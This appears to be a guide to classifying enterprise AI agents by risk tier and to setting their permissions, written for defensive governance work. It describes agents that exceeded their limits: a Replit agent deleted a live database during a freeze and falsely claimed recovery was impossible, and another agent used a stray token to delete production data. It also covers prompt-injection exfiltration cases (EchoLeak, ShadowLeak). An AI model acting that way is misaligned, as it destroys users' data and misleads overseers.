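Using an employee's login gives the agent all of that employee's access, including access left over from previous jobs. It also lets the agent speak as the employee. The World Economic Forum counts acting on the organisation's behalf as a form of authority, alongside reading, writing and transacting. An assistant that sends email from a sales director's account could promise a discount that a customer takes as binding, so it belongs in the transactional tier even if it has no access to a payment system. Giving the agent its own login, as IMDA suggests for OpenClaw,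 makes its permissions much easier to list.

When an agent can change permissions, the reviewer should count both its current access and everything it could grant to itself or to another agent it directs. Parisel notes that an ordinary access review can miss an agent that cannot open sensitive data itself but can approve someone else's access to it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests two limits that make the count manageable. An agent that hands on a task should pass on only the access the task needs, and "meta-permissions" should define which permissions it may grant. If an agent may only grant read access to a fixed list of project folders, a reviewer can classify it as read-write, since granting access changes a system. An agent that can make itself an administrator fits none of the three tiers, because it can reach every action in all of them.

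A company may be unable to inspect the tools in a vendor's agent, but it can inspect the credentials it issued, the connections it switched on and the data it sends. These limit what the agent can do inside the company's systems, whatever tools the vendor has built. They do not show where the data goes afterwards or what the agent might tell customers. Stanford University requires a data risk assessment for every third-party AI system, regardless of its risk level. The company should record in the register that nobody has inspected the tools, and set the tier according to the worst that the credentials permit.

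### What TrustX adds

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which three staff members of the Responsible AI Institute published in July 2026, scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. (It is unrelated to the Agentic Risk & Capability Framework, also called ARC, by Khoo, Foo and Lee of GovTech Singapore and the Singapore University of Technology and Design.) One dimension, action authority, closely resembles the three access tiers: 1 for reading or advising, 2 for creating or modifying content and 3 for full authority to execute transactions. The other eleven are:

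- autonomy, and the scope of the agent's decisions
- temporal coupling, meaning how far one action leads to others over time
- system reach, and blast radius, the number of people a failure would affect
- persistence, meaning what the agent remembers between sessions
- reversibility
- control over other agents
- data sensitivity, aggregation risk and the ways data can leave

In TrustX, a score of 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the high tier, and so does full autonomy. Any scheme that uses averages needs this safeguard. The average has no effect on the tier, because an agent cannot average 1.5, the cut-off for medium, without scoring at least one 2, and a single 2 already makes it medium. TrustX in effect applies the highest-action rule to twelve properties instead of one.

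TrustX is better than the three access tiers at placing an agent that only reads but reads regulated data. The access tiers would put it at the bottom, and TrustX puts it at the top. The drawback is that agents bunch together. Of the seven typical agents scored in the TrustX paper, four are high, three are medium and none is low. The paper accepts that critics may find the framework too restrictive, but argues that no number of low scores should offset a serious one.

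Their own scoring shows how easily a reviewer can make a mistake. They describe transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, but give the typical one a 1 for action authority, the score for agents that only read or advise. A 3 would move it from medium to high risk. They also give it a 1 for reversibility, meaning "fully reversible", which overstates how easily a payment can be undone.

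The framework has not yet been validated. Its scores are hypothetical, and the paper acknowledges that scoring is subjective. It reports no test of whether two reviewers would agree or whether agents in the high tier cause more harm. The Responsible AI Institute says a working group in finance will test systems against shared criteria, including risk classification, which would be a first step toward validation.

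### What the Forum's profile adds

The World Economic Forum's Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, published in May 2026, is a seven-section document that authorises one agent system to work in one workflow, so a company that uses the same product in two departments may need two profiles. The Forum tells organisations to describe each agent's tools, memory and links to other agents before fitting it into the risk classes they already use, because these features can change the risk even when the underlying agent stays the same. The profile contains no formula for assigning a tier.

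The profile adds detail within the tier by classifying every action as permitted, conditional or prohibited. A separate list of consequential events gives, for each one, the reason it matters, whether anyone can reverse it, the checkpoint, the approver and the person to contact if something goes wrong. The highest-action rule establishes only that the invoice pair is transactional. The profile would also record that the pair may pay small invoices alone, needs a clerk's approval for larger ones and may never edit bank details. It must also state which changes would take the agent outside its intended use, so that nobody can gradually turn an invoice agent into a general purchasing agent without a new approval.

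The Forum developed the profile through working-group meetings, workshops and interviews, and calls it an early contribution. It does not report testing whether organisations that use the profile make better decisions or have fewer incidents. The profile requires considerable paperwork, although the Forum lets organisations vary the level of detail with the risk.

Given the current evidence, a sensible approach is to apply the highest-action rule to every agent, use the TrustX dimensions as a checklist for the extra fields, and complete a full profile only for transactional agents and a few others with very sensitive access.

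### A completed register entry

The Forum suggests that its profile can be the basis for an agent register. The entry below borrows from that profile and covers the linked reader and payer at one company. The staff named in it are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Invoice matching and payment. Reader and payer, classified together because the payer acts on the reader's queue |
| Purpose | Match supplier invoices to purchase orders and pay those that agree |
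| Outside its purpose | New suppliers, refunds, payroll |
| Accountable owner | Helen Marsh, head of accounts payable |
| Tier | Transactional |
| Action that sets the tier | Releasing payments |
| Effective permissions | Read the invoice mailbox, purchase orders and match queue; write to the queue; add match notes; pay up to £5,000 to suppliers on file |
| Routes | Mailbox token, purchase-order login, shared queue, match-note tool, bank key. No inherited groups or other sub-agents |
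| Conditions | A clerk approves any payment over £1,000 |
| Prohibited | Editing supplier records |
| Consequential event | Payment to the wrong party; hard to reverse; report to Helen Marsh and the bank at once |
| Autonomy | Acts alone on payments up to £1,000 |
| Data sensitivity | Confidential, including supplier bank details |
| Outside exposure | High: the reader opens attachments from anyone |
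| Built by | In-house team, using an outside company's model |
| How the access was checked | Permission lists exported from the accounts system and bank on 1 October 2026; a test edit of bank details failed |
| Next review | 1 April 2027, or sooner if any tool, credential, link or limit changes |

Only the agent's purpose comes from its description; its permissions come from the systems that grant them. The failed test edit confirms that the login is no longer in the clerks' group.

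## What read-only agents may do

The definition of a read-only agent is too loose to enforce because it doesn't specify which data the agent may read, how much of it, how fast, or who sees the result. The table adds a rule for each of these and applies the rules to the invoice reader as the company first built it, when the reader showed its matches to a clerk on screen and no software used them to make payments. The numbers are illustrative.

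| | Rule for the tier | The invoice reader |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Search, open, compare, calculate, summarise and draft. No creating, changing, deleting or sending | Open invoices and attachments, look up purchase orders, show matches and discrepancies |
| Data | Named sources, and within them only records that the task needs and the person asking may see | The invoice mailbox and open purchase orders |
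| Memory | Nothing kept from one task to the next without approval | Starts afresh with each batch |
| Queries | Caps on requests per minute, records per task and time per query; a stop after repeated failures | 60 lookups a minute, 500 records a batch, a stop after 5 failures |
| Output | Named people or a private working folder; no outside addresses, and no links or images that load by themselves | Plain text on the clerk's screen |
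| Log | Who asked, which agent and task, each tool and destination, each refusal, the result | Clerk, batch, record numbers opened, anything blocked |
| Review | A regular sample of answers and of the largest reads; a new access check after any change | Monthly sample; access check every six months |

Memory has its own row because, as IMDA notes, an agent that can store sensitive data across sessions is riskier than one that does not retain it.

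The log is more important than the tier's low rank suggests. Somebody may notice a record that an agent edited wrongly, but reading doesn't change the data, so the log may be the only sign that an agent opened files it had no reason to open. The log fields in the table roughly follow the minimum in OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, which also advises them to redact sensitive content. If a log included full customer records, anyone who stole the log would have those records too.

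### Drafts for a person

Drafting is hard to classify as read-only because the agent creates something new and has to put it somewhere. A system at Bank of Singapore, a private bank in the OCBC group, shows where read-only access might end. Private banks must establish how a client became rich, mainly to avoid handling the proceeds of crime, and staff write up the answer in a "source of wealth" memo. According to IMDA's case study, the bank's agents read tax submissions, company reports, property documents and dividend statements, and draft the memo according to the bank's guidelines and benchmarks.

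The agents run only when a predefined workflow starts them. Each has a narrow job, such as extracting figures, drafting or checking. None can decide whether to accept a client or grant credit, or how to rate a risk. Designated staff review the work once the system has assessed the income and financial documents, then validate and approve the final result. The earlier review is a good idea because a misread dividend would otherwise carry through the whole memo, and a wrong figure is harder to spot when it is surrounded by fluent prose.

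This kind of drafting belongs in the read-only tier if the draft goes to a screen or a working folder, nothing happens until a person adopts it, and that person can freely discard it. Saving a draft to the client's official file is a write, because colleagues may rely on the draft before anyone has checked it. Placing a draft in an outbox that sends automatically at five o'clock is also a write. The OCBC system qualifies as read-only as long as its memos stay out of the client's file until a reviewer approves them.

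IMDA reports that the bank aimed to make its analysis more consistent and reduce manual work, but it gives no figures for accuracy or for how often reviewers correct a draft. Its account is therefore evidence that a bank can organise the work this way, but not that the memos are right.

### How reading causes harm

IMDA points out that an agent that can only read from a database cannot affect that database, but the agent can still harm the people who rely on its answers, the servers it queries and the people whose data it reads.

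The bank uses reviewers because an agent can cause harm when someone acts on its output. In IMDA's example, an agent invents an inventory figure, and the business reorders far too much or too little. Access controls do not catch this error, because the agent can make it while reading only the data it is allowed to read. The best remedy is to show the source next to each claim so that a reviewer can check a figure in seconds. This helps only if the reviewer looks at the source, and people check less as they come to trust a system.

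An agent can also overload a system by sending too many queries too quickly. The usual example comes from KESQ's *You can't secure what you can't categorize*, an article that the security vendor Oso wrote and a syndication service distributed to news sites. An engineering executive at an unnamed gaming company told Oso about an agent that helped fix production faults. It worked well for weeks, but then it searched the company's monitoring system for the answer to a difficult problem. It sent so many queries that the system failed, and the company shut the agent down.

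This anecdote comes from Oso, which sells permission software and uses the story to introduce an argument for better permissions. Oso gives no request counts or independent confirmation. But overloading a system with requests is an ordinary problem. IMDA lists it among the ways agents cause disruption, and OpenAI tells security teams to test for "runaway" execution and to set limits that software enforces. The agent in Oso's story had permission to query the monitoring system, and such permissions usually don't limit the number of queries.

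The right query limit depends on the system being queried. Huang proposed a cap of 100,000 queries an hour for his fraud detector, or about 28 a second, which a bank's transaction database may handle easily but which may crash a small monitoring server. The report's table also limits the time per query, because one careless query that scans an entire database table can put more load on the system than thousands of small ones. If the live system is very important, the agent can read from a copy.

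Some requests that look like reads also change something. Opening a link in an email can confirm a subscription or use up a one-time code. Opening an emailed invoice can mark it as read, so a clerk who works from unread messages never sees it. Some credit checks leave a mark on the applicant's file that other lenders can see. A write can also be hidden in a tool's code, as it was in the weather tool that also updated the user's profile.

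OpenAI warns that an update may add a write action to a read-only connector (the software link between an agent and another service), and advises companies to block new actions until the connector's owner has reviewed them. To find hidden writes that are already present, a tester can run each tool once against a test account and compare the account before and after.

A read-only agent can also reveal restricted information by combining records. Suppose one file lists the salary for each job grade and another lists each employee's grade, and the company restricts each file to different people. An assistant that can read both files can tell anyone who asks what a particular colleague earns, although neither file contains that fact. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. But IMDA also reports that current login systems don't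 work well when one agent acts for several people with different permissions, as a shared office assistant does.

Even if an agent perfectly limits each user to the data they have permission to see, it can still help them learn more than the access controls anticipated. A manager may have had permission to open five thousand personnel files for years but never had the month needed to compare them, which an agent can do within an hour. Access controls that assumed nobody would make that effort are no longer enough, so the data limit in the specification should reflect what somebody could learn from all the sources together.

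Disclosure is the most serious of these harms because it often cannot be undone. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before a reply is sent limits what the reply discloses, but the agent has already read the sensitive records by then, and the records may still be disclosed through another permitted path. Disclosure does not require an attacker. IMDA notes that an agent may give data away simply because it fails to recognise that the data is sensitive.

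*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* treats some reading as high-risk, putting database access in the same category as sending external email. In its design, a classifier predicts which permissions each request needs, and the system issues only those. An engineering agent asked to summarise one internal page gets permission only to read internal pages, although its department's limits allow twelve other tools. The classifier must be more confident to grant a high-risk permission than a minor one. The paper provides 600 invented tasks for testing such a design but leaves the test itself to later work. It also acknowledges that an attacker who can influence the wording of the task may fool the classifier.

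### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An attacker can steal data through a read-only agent only if the agent has access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to communicate with the outside. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). An agent that meets all three conditions can read the attacker's instruction, follow it, fetch the private data and send it out.

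An attacker can steal private data through a hidden instruction only if the agent has access to that data, reads text from people it shouldn't trust, and can send information out. If the agent can't send anything out, an instruction hidden in an invoice may still produce a false answer, but the attacker learns nothing from it. If the agent reads only text that trusted colleagues wrote, the attacker has no way to instruct it. If it has no private data, there is nothing worth stealing. However, the agent's job may reasonably require any of the three.

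People overlook the condition that the agent can send data out, because they look for a tool called "send". Willison counts any web request, including one that loads an image, and even a link the agent shows for a user to click. All of these can carry data out in a web address.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented flaw of this kind was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Aim Labs, the research group at Aim Security, found it in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak.

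*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an attacker could extract company data through Copilot, even though Copilot could not send email on its own. Copilot could read an employee's email and every file the employee could open, and it drew on messages from outside the company when it answered questions. The attacker needed no account at the company and only had to send an employee a message. If that employee later asked Copilot about work and Copilot drew on the message, its answer could make the employee's own software send internal data to the attacker's server, without a click.

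According to Aim Labs' question-and-answer page, *EchoLeak*, the flaw could have exposed anything in Copilot's working context, including the whole chat history and any files it had fetched. Aim Labs thinks most organisations that used Copilot were probably at risk, because the attack worked with the default settings. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the public learned of it on 11 June. Microsoft reported no known attack on customers.

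Some claims about EchoLeak are overstated. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection being used to extract data from a production system, but Willison lists similar exploits against more than a dozen products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. Aim Labs, which sells a product against such attacks, seems about right in its narrower claim that EchoLeak was the first such exploit in a widely used product to need no particular behaviour from the user.

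Copilot could not send email in this set-up, so a reviewer who listed its tools would have found only searching and reading, and put it in the read-only tier. But the data would have left through the window that displayed the answer, which a list of tools does not include. The output row of the specification therefore rules out links and images that load automatically.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a later leak similar to EchoLeak, called ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The researchers reported that it worked every time in their controlled tests. The outgoing request came from the provider's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and browsers might have seen nothing. Microsoft has also published further Copilot flaws that disclose information, including one in June 2026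 (Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026)).

### The Rule of Two

Filtering out hostile text has a poor record as a defence, although it would be the most convenient one because the agent could keep all three conditions. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, summarises a study in which fourteen researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences and adjusted their attacks until they worked. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most defences had found attack success rates near zero. Participants in a 500-person online contest with a $20,000 prize fund defeated all 12. The study dates from October 2025 and newer models may hold up better, but a company would be unwise to rely on filtering to protect its customer files.

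Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) assumes that filters will sometimes fail. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not run unsupervised, and a person (or some other reliable check) has to approve what it does.

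Willison welcomed Meta's rule because his own covers only data theft, while Meta's third property also includes actions such as deleting a file. For a truly read-only agent, the two rules are nearly the same, because an agent that cannot change state can meet the third property only by communicating externally.

Posting as simonw (2025) in a Hacker News thread also titled *New prompt injection papers*, Willison soon objected that Meta's diagram marked A plus C as safe. An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Meta can partly answer this because B covers sensitive systems as well as private data, so an agent without B should have nothing important to change. But one of Meta's own examples, a research assistant with A and C, fills in forms on arbitrary websites, which belong to other people. The objection applies most strongly to the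 higher tiers, since a read-only agent should not be filling in forms at all.

The rule's narrow scope is a bigger limitation in this tier. Meta says the rule does not cover an agent's mistakes, invented facts or excessive privileges. An agent that reads only trusted internal data satisfies the rule but can still flood a server with requests or misquote a contract.

Meta's examples are useful for deciding which condition to give up. A travel assistant can visit web addresses that trusted sources returned but not ones it made up, so it cannot leak private data by writing it into an address. Another agent might first browse the web with no private data, then switch permanently to internal systems with outside communication turned off. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* describes a system that applies a similar rule automatically, withdrawing the outside channel if a task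 would combine database reading with external email or web requests.

The invoice reader's job is to read strangers' attachments, and it cannot match invoices without the purchase orders, so it has to give up the ability to send data out.

### When read-only agents need stricter controls

An agent classified as read-only needs to be reclassified if one of its requests changes a record that matters, if an update gives a connector a write action that the agent can use, or if software acts on its answers without a person deciding. An agent that answers customers directly may also commit the company to something, which would make it transactional.

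Other agents really are read-only and still need controls that an organisation would normally keep for a higher tier:

- If an agent has private data, untrusted text and a way out, and the organisation cannot remove any of them, a person should approve each outgoing request after seeing both its destination and its contents.
- If a leak would be serious and permanent, as with medical records, the agent needs a read-write agent's review before launch even if it has no obvious way out, because EchoLeak's was not obvious.
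- If the agent queries a live system that the business cannot do without, somebody should test it under load first and be able to cut it off at once. The cap has to be in software, since an instruction in the prompt is only a request.
- If people will act on its advice in a decision that is hard to reverse, they need the sources and enough expertise to disagree with it. Where nobody can check the advice in the time available, approval by a person adds very little, and the agent should not be advising on that decision.

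The invoice reader avoids the first of these only because its output is plain text. If someone later turns on image previews in the clerk's window to make the invoices easier to read, the reader can again send data out through them, and it needs approval for outgoing requests until the previews are turned off.

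## What read-write agents may do

A read-write agent can damage the data it works on, so its specification has to limit how much it may change and ensure that somebody can restore the old data. The table shows such rules for an agent that corrects customers' contact details. The live system is the one the business runs on, not a test copy. The numbers are again illustrative.

| | Rule for the tier | The contact-details agent |
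|---|---|---|
| Records | Named tables and fields, and only records that belong to the task | Phone, email and postal address of current customers |
| Kinds of write | Separate permission to add, overwrite and delete | Overwrites those fields and adds notes; never deletes |
| Quantity | A cap on records per batch, and a stop between batches | 100 records, then a check before the next batch |
| Environment | A test copy unless the task needs the live system | Runs each new kind of correction on a copy first |
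| Preview | Old and new values side by side before the first batch | A clerk checks 20 changes |
| Backup | A copy that the agent can't reach, stored apart from the original | Nightly, under a different login |
| Undo | Old values kept for longer than mistakes usually take to surface, and a restore that somebody has tried | Kept for 30 days; trial restore before each large job |
| Forbidden writes | Logs, backups, permissions, the agent's own instructions, code that other systems run | All of these, plus bank details |

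### Adding, overwriting and deleting

Adding a record doesn't change existing ones, so someone can usually undo it by deleting the new record. But if an agent enters an invoice twice, the company may pay it twice before anyone deletes the duplicate. Undoing an overwrite or a deletion requires an earlier copy of the record, and a deletion may also remove data that depended on the record, such as a customer's order history.

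Most databases have separate permissions for adding, overwriting and deleting data, so it is easy to give an agent the first two without the third. This gives less protection than it seems to, because an agent that can overwrite customers' phone numbers can replace them all with blanks, which has the same effect as deleting them.

A better test is whether the data is recoverable. *Insuring Every Action* classes an overwrite as a modification if the old value can be recovered and as destructive if it can't. In one of its exercises, even deleting out-of-date rows counts as a modification. By the same logic, an ordinary edit becomes destructive if version history is switched off, even though the agent's permissions stay the same.

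### Seven classes and their substitutes

*Insuring Every Action*, by Hao-Hsuan Chen of National Chengchi University in Taiwan, gives each class of action a safe substitute to run in place of a risky write. If the software only refused the write, the person who asked for it would get nothing.

| Class | Example | What runs if the software withholds the action |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Count the rows in a table | Nothing to replace: always allowed |
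| Adding data | Insert a row | Nothing to replace: always allowed |
| Modifying data | Change an address | A record of the difference between old and new, without making the change |
| Destroying data | Remove a whole table | An entry in an audit table describing the proposed deletion |
| Small payments | Issue a coupon | Nothing to replace: always allowed up to a cap |
| Large payments | Issue a refund | A draft for a person to approve |
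| External commitments | Email a customer, file a report | A request to a person, while the agent pauses |

The software classifies each action by what it does, not by the tool's name. For each action in the four classes that have substitutes, it then estimates a "reserve", a deliberately high figure for the extra loss the action could cause compared with its substitute. Each task has a budget. If the reserve fits within the remaining budget, the software deducts it and lets the action run. Otherwise, it runs the substitute. The agent never holds the database password, and its permission for an action lapses if the data changes before the action runs.

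Chen derives a guarantee from this. Let Lₛ be the extra loss at step s, cₛ the reserve, and αₛ the largest acceptable chance that the loss exceeds the reserve. If the αₛ add up to no more than α, then

Pr(total loss ≤ total reserve at every step) ≥ 1 − α

With α at 0.05, total losses stay within the reserves in at least 95% of runs. But this assumes the reserves are high enough, and Chen has not yet checked them against data left out of the estimates.

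### How the framework performed

The main test in *Insuring Every Action* used a real database, three language models and four scenarios, such as cleaning up stale data. Chen recorded 30 runs for each combination, 360 in all, and replayed the same proposed actions under different budgets. With no controls, the average loss across the models was about $1,075. At budgets up to 5,500, the loss was zero because the software allowed no action that needed a reserve. Between 5,750 and 6,250, it allowed some modifications, and average losses were $153 to $227. At 6,500, the budget could cover removing a table, so destructive actions ran in 53.3% of cases and the average loss rose to $947, not far below the loss with no controls.

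The zero at low budgets is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because anything that blocks every risky action will achieve it. The jump at 6,500 is more informative. A budget limits the total loss but doesn't separate sensible deletions from mistaken ones, so an organisation should not let an agent delete important data just because enough budget remains. The substitutes are useful even without the budget.

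Chen also tested a refund simulator and 60 recorded customer-service runs, half from a shop and half from an airline. Small budgets blocked most risky actions in these tests too, and larger budgets released more of them. The paper reports that the database needed 22 times as much reserve as the refund simulator to release half of the agents' authority. But elsewhere it places the database figure outside the range tested, so the exact ratio is doubtful.

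In a smaller test, *Insuring Every Action* ran the models live on two tasks, five times each. One task was to retire a table that looked unused but still mattered. With a budget of 500, the software prevented the loss in all 30 runs. With 6,500, the two OpenAI models destroyed the table every time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five runs. After a first refusal, the models proposed an average of 1.0 to 2.4 further risky actions, so refusing only once would have achieved little. The sample is small, and Chen left out the largest models.

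Chen also tested the controls for workarounds and found two. When a tool that accepts raw database commands sent one to remove a table, the software misclassified it as an external message, gave it a reserve of 230 instead of 1,000, and let it run. Ten $50 coupons also got through, although a single $500 refund did not. Chen fixed both problems by making the software check the command itself and add up related payments, but the fix for raw commands covers only the patterns in the test. An agent could use the coupon trick with data by changing 2,000 records one at a time instead of all at once.

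### Updating 2,000 customer records

Suppose a company has 1,700 customers in Britain and 300 in Ireland, and asks an agent to put their phone numbers in international format. The agent adds the British code to every number, which breaks the Irish ones.

Without limits, the agent finishes within a minute. The next afternoon a driver can't reach a customer in Cork, and all 300 numbers are wrong. The company has a backup from before the job, but nobody has ever restored only part of it. Restoring all of it would erase a day of orders.

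With limits, the agent takes customers in random order, 100 at a time. Before the first batch, a clerk compares 20 old numbers with their replacements. The chance that at least one is Irish is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96%, so the clerk will probably see the error before the agent changes anything. If the clerk misses it, the expected number of wrong records is

wrong records = p × b × k

where p is the share of changes that are wrong, b is the batch size and k is the number of batches completed before somebody notices.

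| Limits | When somebody finds the error | Records changed | Wrong records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The next day | 2,000 | 300 |
| Batches of 100 | At the check after the first batch | 100 | About 15 |
| Batches of 100 | At the check after the third batch | 300 | About 45 |
| Batches and a preview | Before the first batch | 0 | 0 |

A preview is much worse at finding rare errors. If only 20 of the 2,000 changes were wrong, the clerk's sample would have about an 18% chance of including one, so the batch limit would matter more. Random order also matters, because an agent that started with the British customers would complete 17 batches without an error before it reached an Irish one.

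The stop between batches is as important as the batch size. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code, a coding agent, deleted a developer's files at that speed. Without stops, an agent working at that rate would delete twenty batches of 100 files in just over four seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which are folders that redirect to other folders. A limit on which folder an agent may delete therefore has to cover any folders it redirects to.

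Before the job starts, somebody should restore a few records to a test copy and compare them with the originals. The real restore should change only the phone numbers that still match what the agent wrote. Otherwise it will overwrite any correction a customer has since phoned in. The restore won't recall text messages that the company has already sent to the wrong people.

### Replit, July 2025

People use Replit to build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* is a first-hand account of how the agent deleted a live database. SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent nine days building an app. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

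SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent not to change anything. Fortune (2025) reports that the deletion took place during a "code and action freeze", and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. According to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025), the agent had also been told to show all proposed changes before making them. No software enforced either the freeze or the preview.

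Nothing restricted the agent to a development environment. The app used one database for both development and live data, which SaaStr had not realised, so the agent could destroy real records during what looked like development work. Replit soon announced separate databases, with its agent restricted to the development one by default. SaaStr thinks this would have prevented the deletion, but notes that the platform still can't enforce a freeze.

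The agent wrongly told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. The Stack found that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback that covers database changes, and SaaStr eventually recovered the data. If somebody had tested the restore beforehand, Lemkin would not have needed to ask the agent whether recovery was possible.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, and its hosting company, Railway, both published accounts of how an AI agent deleted PocketOS's live database. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment on 24 April when a credential didn't match. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single command, which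 deleted the live database and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds. On the Saturday, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees that the token had access to the whole account and that the command ran immediately. The same deletion through Railway's website would have left 48 hours to undo it. Railway later recovered the data from its own systems, as Tom's Hardware also reports in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

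The two accounts differ on whether PocketOS could have limited the token. Crane, who created it only to manage web domains, says every Railway token has full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. A token limited to the test environment would probably have saved the live database, even if it still allowed deletions.

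PocketOS therefore had no limit on which environments the agent could act in, and one of Railway's two routes to deletion had no undo. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated 1 May, announces that the 48-hour delay now also covers commands like the agent's. This is an improvement, but 48 hours may be too short. If an agent deletes something on a Friday afternoon and nobody checks until Monday morning, the delay will have run out.

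Crane also published the agent's "confession", which lists the rules the agent broke. A model's explanation after the event isn't a reliable account of why it acted, but the text does show that the agent had a rule against destructive commands, which, as at SaaStr, was only text in a prompt.

### Changes that harm somebody else

An agent can also do harm with one small change that the system accepts. A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relays an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had not approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it.

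A batch limit would not have helped, because the agent removed only one person. Backups might not have helped much either. Adding the customer again could put them at the back of the queue, and by then somebody else may have taken the place. The missing limit concerned whose records the agent could change. An assistant acting for one customer should be able to alter only that customer's bookings, and the gym's system is the best place to enforce this. (A booking may also commit the user to pay, which would put the assistant in the transactional tier.)

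The Five Eyes guidance gives a hypothetical example of access that is too broad for the job. An organisation wants an agent to install security patches, so it lets the agent write anywhere in its computers' file systems. A malicious employee asks the agent to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, although the employee is outside the privileged IT group. The deleted logs might have been evidence of the employee's wrongdoing.

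An agent that installs patches doesn't need permission to delete logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents where they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The agent should also check whether the person asking has the right to give the order, but a mistake in that check does much less damage if the agent can't write to the logs.

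### Writes that enlarge an agent's powers

Permission changes need a stricter class than ordinary edits. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. Writes to code, instructions and memory belong in the same class because they can also expand an agent's powers.

Code written by an agent can change systems the agent can't access, because a program runs with the permissions of whatever runs it. For example, a coding agent with no access to the customer database can still write a script that deletes customer records. If the company's release system has that access and runs new code automatically, the agent can in effect delete those records.

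Many agents read a file of standing rules at the start of each task, and an agent that can edit the file can remove the rule requiring it to ask before deleting. Memory can make a prompt injection last. If an agent saves hostile text from an email in its notes, it may read that text again weeks later during an unrelated task.

The seven classes in *Insuring Every Action* don't separate ordinary writes from those that a person's computer, another program or an agent will later treat as code, an instruction or a permission. For example, adding a row to a permissions table can give somebody access, but the paper's definitions count it as adding data, which the software always allows at no cost. An organisation that adopts the classes needs an eighth for such writes.

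Instead of making a change directly, a read-write agent can safely propose it in a separate copy, and the change takes effect only when someone other than the agent accepts it. Software teams already work this way with code, so a coding agent can remain in the read-write tier as long as it can't accept its own changes and has no live credentials where it runs its tests.

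## What transactional agents may do

An action is transactional when it creates an obligation to somebody outside the organisation, or gives an outsider good reason to rely on it. Such an action is hard to undo because the outsider now has a say. The table applies this test to some common actions.

| Action | What the outsider gets | Transactional? |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a supplier | Money, which the supplier will treat as its own | Yes |
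| Refunding a customer | The same | Yes |
| Placing an order | A promise to pay | Yes |
| Accepting a contract's terms | Rights against the company | Yes |
| Telling a customer what the company will do | An assurance the customer may act on | Yes, if relying on it is reasonable |
| Filing a return with a regulator | A formal statement with legal effect | Yes |
| Asking suppliers for prices | Nothing yet | No, unless the request commits the company to buy |
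| Moving money between the company's own accounts | Nothing | No |
| Saving a draft order | Nothing | No |

Paying a genuine bill ends an obligation instead of creating one, but the supplier relies on the payment when it closes the debt and spends the money. A transfer between the company's own accounts isn't transactional, but a tool that can make one can often pay outsiders too, and if it can, the agent belongs in this tier. A subsidiary counts as an outsider if it is a separate company.

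### The specification

Suppose a chain of garages has an agent that orders spare parts and pays for them. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| | Rule for the tier | The parts agent |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | Named kinds only; a person handles the rest | Orders for stock parts, and payments for parts that have arrived |
| Counterparties | An approved list that the agent can't edit | 40 existing suppliers; new bank details stay blocked until someone has phoned the supplier |
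| Each payment | A maximum amount | $2,000 |
| Each day | A maximum total across all suppliers, including scheduled payments | $20,000 in any 24 hours |
| Expiry | A date on which the authority lapses unless its owner renews it | The last day of each month |
| Cancellation | A delay before the commitment becomes final | One working day between release and sending |
| Duties | Whoever prepares a payment can't release it | The agent prepares; separate software or a person releases |
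| Statements | Approved wording, or a person's approval | Standard order forms only |
| Record | The limits in force, who set them, the counterparty, the amount and the evidence | Order, delivery record, invoice and release decision |

A company can create a cancellation window by holding each payment for a day before sending it to the bank. The payment then resembles the partially reversible trades in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. The window is useful only if somebody checks the payments during that day. For an order or a contract, the company needs the other side to agree to a right to cancel.

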